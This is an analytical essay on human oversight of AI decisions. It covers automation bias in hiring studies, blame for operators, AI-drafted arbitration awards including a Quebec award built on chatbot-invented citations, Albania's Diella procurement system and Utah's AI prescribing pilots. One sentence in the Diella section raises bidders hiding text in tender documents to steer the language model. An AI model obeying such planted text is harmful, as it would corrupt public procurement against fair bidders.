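These arguments depend on people departing from a recommendation when they have reason to, and experiments give mixed evidence on whether they do. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites Wilson and Caliskan's finding that models screening CVs favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of cases. It also describes an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The 90 per cent is a maximum, so people may usually have followed the advice less often. The comparison with unaided choices is more informative because it suggests that people took on a preference they did not otherwise show, which is close to the gap Zeiser describes.

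Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from an ordinary system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

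Despite the equal rates, the professionals were not obeying the AI. EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team's account of the research, reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". They used their freedom to disagree, but did not distinguish fair advice from unfair advice. Their choices also matched their own preferences as closely with AI as without it. By that measure, the decisions remained their own, but this did not protect applicants when those preferences were unfair. The team's later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

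The professionals may have relied on established habits that the people in the other experiment lacked, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure. Together they suggest that the power to override, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, does little to correct bias unless the person can recognise it. New York City instead bans automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public. An audit could show that a test puts women at a disadvantage, but it would not show the recruiter whether the test deserves a weight of 0.6.

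Baum and colleagues would expect explanations to help people tell good advice from bad. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) tested something similar with 200 people who classified prices online with help from AI. Some of them also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct first answer to a wrong recommendation, and from a wrong first answer to a correct recommendation.

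Explanations had opposing effects on switches to wrong answers. The greater transparency was directly associated with fewer of these switches. But it was also associated with more trust in the system's competence and a tendency to see the system as responsible for the outcome, and both of these were linked to more switches to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on switches to correct answers. The shift in responsibility is awkward for Baum and colleagues, who want explanations so that the human can bear responsibility. Still, the participants were classifying prices, which have correct answers, and had little to lose. A manager who has to defend a rejection to April might read an explanation more critically.

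Walton argues that the problem will get worse as systems improve, because a good record makes it reasonable to stop checking. Walton compares this to the space shuttle Challenger. A component had repeatedly performed outside its tested limits, and each safe return made the next launch look safer. If a system's rankings have been right 500 times, the recruiter has little reason to examine the next one, even if it is wrong.

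Keeping a person in charge does not reliably improve results either. Hill cites a review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, though this varied by task. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to remove the recruiter wherever the system does better by itself. The case for keeping her would then have to rest on ownership or accountability, and if she approves the top name without thinking, her approval does little to make the decision her own.

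### Who gets the blame

Her presence does add someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but they were acting on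 misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. She also cites section 91.3, the American rule on captains, and argues that software has taken over much of the control while the responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

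Elish works from accident histories and press coverage, so she shows that this pattern occurs but not how often. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault through months of inquiries. Hiring may resemble this case more than it resembles a plane crash, because discrimination tends to emerge slowly, through complaints and statistics, which gives investigators time to look at the software supplier.

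The 2026 conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments, with 780 participants in total, that measured blame directly. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly classified a hospital patient as low priority, and the patient then died. They rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

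The first experiment, with 260 people, compared three arrangements: the system's classifications needed the nurse's approval, she supervised and could intervene, or the system ran without her. People held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two, but when she had no role her rating differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large. Ratings for the IT staff and the board also differed between the third arrangement and the other two, by more than 0.73 standard deviations. The system's rating hardly changed, though whether it makes sense to hold software responsible is a separate question.

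Lawyers and regulators attach great importance to the difference between approving a decision and supervising one, which also determines whether the nurse has final authority. The participants largely ignored this difference. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 legal study, offers a possible reason: people may consider someone's duties and opportunities to prevent an error as well as what that person did.

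The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital had set the system up to meet two conditions for meaningful human control proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive, and at least one person must understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. Whether the hospital met these conditions had a fairly small effect on how much responsibility participants assigned to the IT staff and the board. After allowing for the other factors, it accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. It had no detectable effect on the nurse's rating.

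This supports part of Elish's argument. Participants blamed the people higher up for a badly designed system, but they did not blame the nurse any less. They were members of the public judging a fictional death, and they might be more forgiving of a recruiter who turned down the wrong applicant. If they judged the recruiter the same way, an employer could not protect her from blame by describing her role as supervision, and they would not blame her less because nobody could properly oversee the system. Their blame would also be poor evidence that the decision was hers, since they blamed the nurse equally whether or not anyone understood the system she was using.

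## Arbitration awards drafted by AI: whether the person who signs must have reasoned

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private person settle it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them, and the loser can't appeal merely because it is wrong. In the United States, a judge can annul an award if the arbitrator was biased, misbehaved or exceeded the powers the parties had granted, and for few other reasons. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), said that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

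The parties accept this because they chose the arbitrator, or at least the process for appointing one. If no court will check the reasoning afterwards, it matters a good deal whether the arbitrator reasoned through the case.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers arbitrations, launched a tool it calls the AI arbitrator. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Despite the tool's name, a human arbitrator issues every award.

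Suppose a roofer claims $60,000 from a warehouse owner for replacing rotten boards. The contract required written approval for extra work, and the roofer has only an email from the owner saying "do what you need to". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how the case would proceed. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and each party confirms or corrects the summary. The system then writes up the case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues, and the parties can comment on this for the arbitrator. The owner might comment that his email was about a blocked gutter.

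The parties see nothing more until the award is issued. The human arbitrator reviews and edits the system's summaries of the key issues. The system then analyses each issue and might conclude, for instance, that the email counted as written approval. The arbitrator can give it feedback on each analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The roofer and the owner never see the analyses or the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

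The arbitrator must catch any errors before issuing the award, and the AAA promises in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that "the decision—and accountability—stays human". She can check the draft more easily than the recruiter can check a ranked list, because the draft gives its reasons and cites the record. But she still starts from the draft's interpretation of the email, and it is easier to accept a well-written argument than to notice one that was left out.

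Few parties seem to have used the tool in its first months. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said in January 2026 that it had received a very large number of requests, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI in legal work, *SB 574* (2026). But the tool had produced no awards by March, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). This was partly because both sides have to agree to use it, and a party that expects to lose has little incentive to agree to a faster process.

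The AAA advertises savings of 20 to 25 per cent in time and at least 35 per cent in cost. It now calls these "early results", but it published the same figures in October 2025, before the tool opened, and attributed them at the time to "early testing". The figures also don't measure whether the awards are right, which is hard to establish in arbitration because proceedings are confidential and appeals rarely expose mistakes.

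During 2026 the AAA added a procedure for replies on counterclaims and a Resolution Simulator, which makes a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one party's submission. It also planned to extend the AI arbitrator to other kinds of dispute later that year. The AI arbitrator's page, which lists prizes the tool won in 2026, still describes it as a service for two-party construction cases decided on documents.

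### LaPaglia v. Valve

The AAA's tool tells the parties in advance that AI will draft the award. John LaPaglia claimed that an arbitrator had used AI without telling him. He had brought a competition claim against Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam. An AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, ruled for Valve in January 2025. The 29-page award came 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. In April LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul it.

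His evidence was circumstantial. The award mentioned horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China, none of which, he said, had come up in the case. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), he also alleged that Saydah had talked about using AI to write articles and had wanted to finish quickly because of a trip to the Galapagos Islands. His lawyer's clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI.

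LaPaglia argued that Saydah had exceeded his powers. The arbitration agreement gave the decision to "a neutral arbitrator", who had to provide a written decision and a statement of reasons. Courts had annulled awards when someone other than the appointed arbitrator took part in the decision, and LaPaglia said they should do the same when the other participant was a machine.

Valve replied that the only evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph. It added that another arbitrator had recently penalised LaPaglia's lawyer for citing cases that AI had made up, and that the petition itself misattributed a quotation to an 1853 case. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, as it must for a federal court to hear it. The court did not rule on whether Saydah had used AI or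 whether that would have mattered.

LaPaglia's evidence was thin. Asking ChatGPT who wrote a paragraph proves very little, and human arbitrators also include points in their awards that nobody argued. His legal argument is stronger. If an agreement names a person as arbitrator and requires that person's reasons, an award whose reasoning came from a chatbot is not what the parties agreed to.

### An award based on cases that did not exist

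Four months later, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court judge accepted a similar argument, supported by much better evidence. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months in which it had beds ready but received no payment. The contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the care home took nearly three years. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. He cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award to support his reasoning, but none of them existed.

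Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award because of how Jeanniot had reached it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. Sheehan did not find that Jeanniot had got the law wrong, and said that even an error of law would not have been enough to annul the award. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld similar notice requirements, so a new arbitrator could properly dismiss the claim again.

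He argues first that the parties select an arbitrator for his expertise and integrity, and can expect him to decide the case himself. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential, partly so that the award reflects only their own opinion. And writing reasons is part of deciding. Sheehan quoted an earlier judgment, which said that people with judicial duties know they often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

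The fake citations prove that Jeanniot had not read the cases, but he might still have made up his mind at the hearing and used a chatbot only to write up his decision. Even then, he would have skipped the stage at which he was most likely to discover a mistake. Sheehan went further and concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority. The citations alone cannot establish that, but the inference was reasonable on the balance of probabilities, since every authority Jeanniot relied on for his own reasoning was false.

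Sheehan also quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who writes that the test is whether the deciding court itself has given an acceptable justification, not whether somebody could give one. So producing real cases that supported the same result would not have helped the health authority. In *Pintarich*, there was no decision at all because the mental process was missing, whereas here the award stood until the losing side got a judge to annul it.

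Under the ruling, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and AI tools, provided they remain responsible for the reasons. An award with one false citation on a minor point might still stand. Horton doubts that a made-up citation would be enough to annul an award in the United States.

The ruling will also be hard to apply once the obvious errors disappear. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such errors. If Jeanniot's chatbot had cited real cases accurately, the award would probably have stood, even though he would have done no more of the thinking himself.

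### What judges may not delegate

Sheehan relied partly on the Canadian Judicial Council's September 2024 guidelines, which forbid judges to delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". The rule is older than AI, since it treats software the same way as a capable clerk.

Colombia's Constitutional Court had considered the question a month before those guidelines appeared, in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). A mother had gone to court over her autistic son's health care, including her insurer's fees and transport to his therapies. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the health rights of autistic children and copied both the questions and the answers into his reasons, according to a bulletin from Mi Manizales del Alma (2024). The Constitutional Court had to decide whether he had denied the parties a fair process.

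The court held that he had not, because he had reached and justified his decision before using ChatGPT. Judges in Colombia may use such tools, but not to replace their own reasoning about the facts, the evidence and the outcome. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to send the ruling to every judicial office in the country.

The AAA's process runs in the opposite order, since the arbitrator receives an analysis and a draft before she has to commit to a decision. She could write down a provisional view first, which would take little time in a case like the roofer's, but the AAA doesn't mention this step. Deciding first doesn't guarantee that the person who signs has reasoned, though. A judge can decide on a hunch and then have a chatbot supply the reasons, which is roughly what Jeanniot is accused of.

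Colombia's Supreme Court later reviewed a case in which a criminal judge's office had uploaded a signed draft verdict before the trial ended. The office said that the upload was a mistake and the draft was not final. El Cronista reported that the court found signs of generative AI in the analysis of the evidence and sent the case to another judge. The court warned that such tools cannot take over judicial functions, but it reassigned the case because of doubts about neutrality, which a draft written without AI could also have raised.

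California has taken a milder approach to judges. A court standard advises those who use generative AI to keep confidential information out of public systems, check the output, remove biased material and consider disclosing their use of AI. Los Angeles County's main court is testing an AI clerk that helps judges. Legislators considered requiring judges to disclose any reliance on AI in researching or drafting a ruling, but the law they passed only requires the state's Judicial Council to review the standard.

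The same law is much stricter with arbitrators. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must tell the parties first and, where practical, let them comment. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, and under California's usual timetable it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

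The AAA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought that an earlier version would keep the AI arbitrator out of California. Legislators later dropped several of the more detailed prohibitions, including one on giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but they kept the words "any part". The AAA can argue that its arbitrators delegate the drafting and still make the decision themselves, but that argument is weak if Sheehan is right that writing reasons is part of deciding. The law also makes no exception for parties who agree to use AI, and Horton warned in February that a categorical state ban could conflict with federal arbitration law.

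### Whether judges must be open to judgement themselves

These rules forbid delegation, but they don't explain why a machine couldn't openly be given the job of judging. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer a reason unrelated to accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a man of theft knows that she could one day be tried herself, so she can think "there but for the grace of God go I". The conviction is then an act of self-government, because people who live under the law are applying it to one another.

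A machine can't trade places with a defendant, since it has no liberty to lose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest, half in jest, that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. They mean the argument to hold even if machines produced better results in every respect.

Role-reversibility differs from accountability as Bovens defines it. Judges in many countries are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so they may face few personal consequences for a bad one, but they can still go to prison for theft like anybody else.

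However, if role-reversibility means being liable to the same charge, it disqualifies many human judges. A judge who is a citizen by birth can't be deported, though she may order deportations every week. An adult judge in a youth court can't be tried as a child, and a wealthy judge is unlikely to be accused of benefit fraud.

A looser version would require only that judges live under the same legal system and could lose the same kinds of things, such as their freedom or their home. The deportation judge would then qualify, because a court could still imprison her or separate her from her family, but software would not. This is a much weaker requirement, and it is doubtful how much sympathy it produces in someone who knows she will never be in the defendant's position. It works best for juries drawn from the whole population, which are the paper's main example.

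Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects to the argument on different grounds. He accepts that role-reversibility matters when humans judge, but thinks it matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, if the worry is that judges will impose punishments they would not accept themselves, parliament could cap sentences and auditors could test a system for harshness. Defenders of role-reversibility can reply that this leaves out self-government, because citizens whom a well-audited machine treated well would still not be judging one another. The disagreement is then much the same as the one between people who judge authority by its results and people who don't.

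In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. If mercy just means a lighter sentence for someone who deserves some leniency, a program can hand one down. Their claim is more plausible if mercy has to come from a person who sees that she might have done what the defendant did. But then their argument assumes that a judge's ability to change places with the defendant is valuable, which is what the appeal to mercy was supposed to show.

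None of this matters much for the roofer and the warehouse owner. Neither risks prison, and mercy has little place in a dispute over $60,000 of roofing. The Quebec contract expressly barred the arbitrator from changing its terms. A construction lawyer who arbitrates such cases may never hire a roofer or repair a roof, but since the parties appointed her, nobody thinks this makes her award illegitimate.

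### Parties who choose a machine

Suppose the roofer and the owner went further than the AAA allows and agreed that a program would decide their dispute with no human review. Both know how the program works and have lawyers, and either could have insisted on a human arbitrator. This arrangement doesn't seem to wrong anyone. Two companies can agree to settle a small debt by tossing a coin, and most people would think the loser ought to pay, even though a coin toss involves no understanding of the debt and produces no reasons for the result.

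Consent can therefore give a decider a mandate even if the decider does no reasoning. It also addresses much of the worry about self-government, since the parties govern themselves by choosing how to end their own dispute. A criminal defendant's position is different because the public judges him whether or not he consents, and his agreement to be judged by a machine would not settle whether the public may leave the judging to one.

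Whether American courts would enforce a fully automated award is uncertain. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which favours the parties' choice, but she thought an award with no human signing off on it would be open to question. The statute's age is one reason for caution. Another is that if the owner refuses to pay, the roofer will ask a public court to make him, and the court may reasonably care how the award it is enforcing was made. Sheehan gave public confidence in arbitration as one of his reasons for annulling Jeanniot's award.

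The value of consent also depends on the circumstances in which people give it. An AAA official said of the AI arbitrator that "no one can force you to do it", and for now a party that declines gets an ordinary arbitration. But parties can agree to it in their contract, before any dispute arises, and the AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. Workers and customers often accept arbitration in standard terms that they can't negotiate and may not read. Their consent to an AI clause in those terms would be about as informed as their consent to the rest. If they chose AI after the dispute had arisen, with a human arbitrator available at no extra cost, that would be much better evidence that they wanted it.

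Even well-informed parties consent only to a particular process. Those who use the AAA's tool have agreed to let AI draft the award, so they can hardly complain that it did. But they have also agreed to have a human arbitrator review the analysis and decide the case. If she signs the draft unread, she gives them a process they did not choose, much as Jeanniot did, and their consent to AI is no defence. They would have trouble finding out, because they never see the draft. The AAA could make this easier to check by keeping the draft and a record of the arbitrator's changes for a court to inspect. An unchanged draft would not prove that she hadn't thought about it, since she might have agreed with every word, but a court could at least ask her why she changed nothing.

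## Albania's AI minister: whether software can hold public office

The American Arbitration Association keeps a person's name on every award, but in September 2025 Albania's government gave a ministerial title to software. The prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Diella would gradually take over public procurement, the process by which public bodies buy goods, services and building work. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Thirteen months later, Albania's Constitutional Court held that Diella was not a minister in the legal sense, but it left the decrees behind the appointment in force.

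### From chatbot to cabinet

Albania's National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, built Diella with Microsoft, which supplied language models from OpenAI through its cloud service. AKSHI wrote the scripts and workflows that guide the system's responses. The first version, in January 2025, was a text chatbot that helped people navigate e-Albania, the government's online services portal. A later version added speech and an animated woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. By mid-2025, people had used Diella to obtain more than 36,000 documents, but the portal's existing software produced those documents.

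This work needed no authority. Diella helped people reach a service, and it did not decide whether they were entitled to it.

President Bajram Begaj made the change of status in two decrees. Decree 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible for creating and running a virtual minister. Decree 333, three days later, appointed the rest of the cabinet and included another sentence about the virtual minister. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the result as a virtual ministry led by Diella, alongside 16 ordinary ministries. Begaj took half the time the Constitution allows for the cabinet appointments.

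On 18 September Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar said, "I'm not here to replace people, but to help them." Opposition members protested, and one of their leaders, Gazment Bardhi, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy". The session ended after 25 minutes without the customary debate on the new government, which 82 Socialist members voted in. A prime minister answers to parliament, and this was its first chance to question Rama about the system he had become responsible for. The opposition's protest helped waste that chance, though members could not have questioned the avatar anyway because its speech was recorded.

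### What Diella has decided

Rama made his promise about corruption before the transfer of procurement began. In October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for members of parliament, but this announcement was unrelated to tenders.

The Constitutional Court's account of Diella's work, published in November 2026, is much more modest than Rama's. It describes a platform used to process data in procurement and tendering. According to the headline of 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the platform exercises no public functions. Neither account identifies a contract that Diella has awarded or a bidder it has excluded.

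"Processing data" could mean clerical work, such as checking that each bidder has attached a tax certificate. It could also mean scoring every bid and passing a ranking to an official who always approves the top-ranked bid. Diella would have no final authority in either case, but in the second it would largely determine who got the contract. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's credit scores as decisions for this reason.

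To test Rama's promise, auditors would have to compare tenders with and without Diella. They could look at how often only one company bids, how far prices exceed the estimate, and how many complaints succeed. If the government introduces Diella alongside other anti-corruption reforms, those reforms could also explain any improvement.

### The opposition's challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the two provisions on the virtual minister. They argued that the decrees created a new ministerial structure and assigned powers with no basis in the Constitution or in law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). They also argued that the decrees infringed the constitutional guarantees for appointing a minister.

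The court took up the case in May 2026, working from documents, and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its statement. The judges noted that they had never had to consider AI before. They said that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, or the responsibility and accountability that go with them, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers.

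The 39 members lost, although this sounds like a victory for them, because the majority found that their case did not qualify under any of the three headings it considered in article 131 of the Constitution. That article lists the kinds of case the court can hear.

One heading covers normative acts, which lay down general rules. The majority held that the wording about the virtual minister could have a legal effect on one individual, the prime minister, but created no new powers or structures. Another covers disputes between branches of the state over their powers. The court said such a dispute can exist whatever the bodies involved say about it, but the 39 members were neither a party to one nor directly harmed by one. The last heading covers the eligibility of constitutional officials, including ministers. The majority could find no actual official whose eligibility it could check, whatever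 the decrees called Diella.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes passages in which the court describes the virtual minister as an AI program without physical form. According to the court, it is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, so it has no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister and which other positions a minister may not hold therefore do not apply to it. The court added that Diella does not have a ministry, because a ministry has an organisational structure, assets and legal responsibility for what it does.

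Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have struck down both provisions as incompatible with the Constitution.

A judge could reach that result while agreeing with everything the majority said about software. If Diella cannot be a minister, it is odd for a presidential decree to provide for one, and people are entitled to take such documents at face value. Pintarich did so with the tax office's letter, and Justice Kerr thought the office should be held to it. The majority could reply that a misleading title is a matter for voters and parliament, and that a constitutional court should not strike down words that have no legal effect on anyone except the prime minister.

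### A title without an office

The majority's reasoning has an awkward result. If the decrees had named a businessman as minister for procurement, the court could have examined whether he was eligible and whether his other positions disqualified him. The court did not apply these tests to Diella because, in the majority's view, the software held no office and had no authority. For the same reason, the court found nothing in the appointment to annul.

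The outcome makes legal sense. A rule that bars ministers from running companies has no purpose when the "minister" is a program, so the court would have achieved little by testing Diella against it. But the checks on ministers also protect the public from having the wrong people in charge of contracts. Diella's builders and managers may have interests of their own, and the eligibility rules for ministers do not apply to them just because they work on something called a minister.

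The title may also give Diella some practical authority, even though it confers no legal power. A junior procurement officer might hesitate to depart from a ranking that came from "the minister", just as she might hesitate to contradict a human minister. She could defend her decision by citing the ruling, because Diella has no power to instruct her. But she has to know about the ruling and feel secure enough in her job to rely on it.

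It is unclear how firmly later judges will apply the court's principle, because the majority did not need it to reject the case. A proper test would come if a losing bidder argued that software had in effect awarded a contract, because that bidder, unlike the 39 members, would have suffered a direct loss.

The opposition had also attacked the part of the arrangement that did most for accountability. Decree 331 made an identifiable person, Rama, responsible for Diella, and the majority thought its wording could have no other legal effect. If the 39 members had won, Rama would still have led the government but would no longer have been expressly responsible for the system. Their complaint was still reasonable, because a president who can add responsibilities to an office by decree might later add less welcome ones.

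### Who answers for a tender

In a hypothetical example, a regional hospital wants a new heating system. One firm offers to install it for €1.9 million, and another for €2.1 million with a longer guarantee. Diella ranks the more expensive bid first, a hospital official signs the award, and the lower bidder complains.

Under the court's principle, using Diella could not transfer the hospital's power to award the contract. The official has to defend the award and cannot reply that the minister chose the winner. This helps the cheaper firm, because it knows whom to challenge and a tribunal can annul the award without first deciding what Diella is.

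The official may nevertheless have no idea why a longer guarantee was worth €200,000. AKSHI's staff could explain the instructions they gave the system, but they did not train the language model. OpenAI's engineers did, but they have never heard of the hospital. Rama could tell parliament why he wanted an AI system in procurement, but he would know little about boilers. Each of them can explain their own part, but perhaps none can answer the firm's question.

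A long-standing but partial remedy is for the hospital to publish its criteria before anyone bids, including how many points a year of guarantee is worth, so that the firm can recalculate the result. The hospital's managers would then own the judgement about guarantees, much as a company's managers can own the weights in a hiring system. This works less well for criteria such as the quality of a design, where somebody has to judge each bid.

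The position would be worse if the hospital let Diella's ranking take effect without a signature. Since the software has no public powers, it would be doubtful whether anyone had awarded the contract. If the hospital came to regret the result, it could try to disown it, as the Australian tax office disowned its letter, by which time the winning firm might already have ordered the boilers. Parliament could prevent this with a deeming provision. The two decrees made Rama responsible for the system in general, but did not make him the author of each award.

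### The case for an official nobody can bribe

None of this refutes Rama's argument, which starts from a real weakness of human officials. They can be bribed because they want things like money or a job for a cousin, and Diella has no use for either. It also has no family to threaten, which would help where bidders are willing to intimidate officials. Erjon Curraj, who warned in Balkan Insight in September 2025 about gaps in accountability, unfair procedures and cyberattacks, still thought the ambition was "not misplaced". He pointed out that standard criteria and digital records could leave officials less discretion and make oversight easier.

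Someone who judges authority by its results might accept a mediocre evaluator if it were free of corruption. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest officials pick the best bid in 90 per cent of tenders and Diella does so in 75 per cent. Suppose also that 30 in every 100 tenders are corrupt, and that the best bid wins 20 per cent of those. Officials overall then pick the best bid in 0.9 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 69 tenders out of 100. If Diella removes the corruption, it picks the best bid in 75. On Raz's service conception, a result like this could justify deferring to Diella, even though honest officials are better at the job.

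The calculation assumes that all the corruption happens when officials compare the bids. Allegations at AKSHI concern an earlier stage. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) are investigating the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj. They suspect that the criteria in several high-value tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) reported that the wider case involves several people and that the alleged offences include money laundering and unlawful competition through violence. These were still allegations in October 2026, and the reported ones do not involve Diella.

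Rigged criteria would defeat an honest evaluator. If the hospital's tender required bidders to have installed three systems from one manufacturer, and only one firm in the country had done so, Diella would apply the rules correctly and exclude every other bidder. In the invented figures, if all 30 corrupt tenders were rigged in this way, Diella would pick the best bid in 0.75 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 58.5 tenders out of 100, compared with the officials' 69. It would beat them only if nearly two thirds of the corrupt tenders went wrong when officials compared the bids. Whether Diella would improve Albania's procurement therefore depends on at which stage its tenders go wrong.

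People can also corrupt the system through those who run it. An official who takes a bribe can usually corrupt only the tenders he handles, while someone who alters Diella's instructions could affect every tender in the country. A bidder might also hide text in its documents to influence the language model. But a central system can keep complete records, and an auditor who finds an improper change to the instructions can trace every award it affected. Whether centralisation is a danger or a safeguard would therefore depend on the auditor's independence.

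Diella wants nothing, so nobody can bribe it or deter it with a threat of punishment. Karçanaj, by contrast, faces legal restrictions whatever the outcome of her case, and prosecutors can put their suspicions to her. The Supreme Court replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month, as Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported in October 2026. If Diella's awards favoured one company, a court could annul them and the government could switch the system off. That may be enough for a bidder who only wants a fair result, but it would not deter the person who had altered Diella's instructions, so investigators would still have to find that person.

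Albania could get much of the benefit without treating Diella as a minister. Before a tender opens, the system could flag any draft criteria that only one company is likely to meet. It could also score the bids separately from the officials, who would have to explain in writing any award to a lower-ranked bidder. A bribed official would have to invent a reason and leave it on file. Honest officials could still overrule a bad recommendation, so the hospital would not have to give up their better judgement to catch corrupt colleagues. This works only if someone reads the explanations and officials don't always follow the ranking to avoid the paperwork.

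## AI prescribing in Utah: whether good results are enough

In two pilot schemes, Utah lets companies use AI to prescribe medicines, which American law normally reserves for doctors and other licensed professionals. The AI has no title, unlike the software to which Albania's government gave a title but no legal power. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, while Nolla Health's writes new ones for acne. Doctors approve every prescription at first, but both companies plan eventually to send prescriptions to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them.

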